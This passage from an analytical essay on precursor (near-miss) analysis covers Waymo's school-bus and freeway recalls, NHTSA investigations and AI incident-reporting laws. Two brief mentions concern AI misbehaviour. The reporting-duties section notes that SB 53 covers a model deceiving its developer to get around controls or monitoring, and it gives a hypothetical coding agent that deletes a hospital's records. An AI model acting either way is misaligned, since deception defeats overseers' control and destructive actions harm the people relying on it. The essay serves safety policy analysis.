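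To do this, an AI developer would have to record which safeguards worked and which failed in each near miss. It would also need a model of the accident sequences, revised whenever a new release changed them, and failure rates for the remaining safeguards. Fault injection could help to measure those rates. Companies would probably also have to pool their results. The NRC's programme has always estimated the risk from all plants together, and it publishes its precursors in an online database.

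Waymo does some of this. Its monitoring of cars in use detected a school-bus violation that had injured nobody and brought no ticket, and its safety committee began comparing the risk with that of human drivers. But its recall report does not give the probability that such an event would have injured a child. Anthropic judged that its models' unintended actions on real websites had minimal impact. A precursor analysis would also estimate how much worse the impact might have been.

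### The school-bus recall

A repair made after a near miss is based on a hypothesis about the cause, which can be wrong or incomplete. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

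The cause was an interaction between a software release and an existing feature that kept Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The release, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

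Waymo deployed the release broadly only in mid-September, and the first known violation was on 22 September. The weeks of limited use had therefore not exposed the fault, perhaps because it could appear only around a stopped school bus. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

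The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and The Robot Report says five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were getting on and off buses, which would have prevented further violations whatever the cause was.

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

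This violation had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over the duty to wait, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person. The investigators have not determined the probable cause, and one case is weak evidence of how many of the others involved remote staff.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a fix for school bus safety violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

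A majority of incidents after the fix shows that the problem had not ended when Waymo filed the recall, but it doesn't prove that the fix was useless, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before. Suppose there were ten incidents a week in the eight weeks before the fix was complete, and three a week in the 35 school weeks after it. The fix would have cut the rate by 70%, yet 105 of the 185 incidents would have come after it.

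Waymo could have worked out in advance how long it would take to test the fix. It had received twelve citations in 50 days, or about one every four days, so about two weeks without any would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold fall would have taken about four months without any. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, its later changes probably helped, though a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a citation.

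The same thing happened with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove into closed freeway sections in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed service from 25 June. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eleven more cases between 1 October and 9 November. Starting on 11 November, California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo's interim remedy is to keep its whole fleet off freeways.

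### Reporting duties

Regulators can learn from near misses only if they hear about them, and the main AI laws focus on harm that has already occurred. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents that meet the law's definition involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

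New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss has none of these results. If a coding agent deleted a hospital's records and a backup restored them before anyone was affected, the developer would probably not have to report the incident under the European definition.

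A broader reporting duty would bring in many reports of little importance. Of the 165 event reports that the NRC's programme reviewed for 2024, 156 did not lead to a precursor. An AI product with millions of users could produce that many reports in an hour. A workable rule would therefore need a threshold based on how likely each event was to become an accident, and developers would need risk models to calculate that likelihood.
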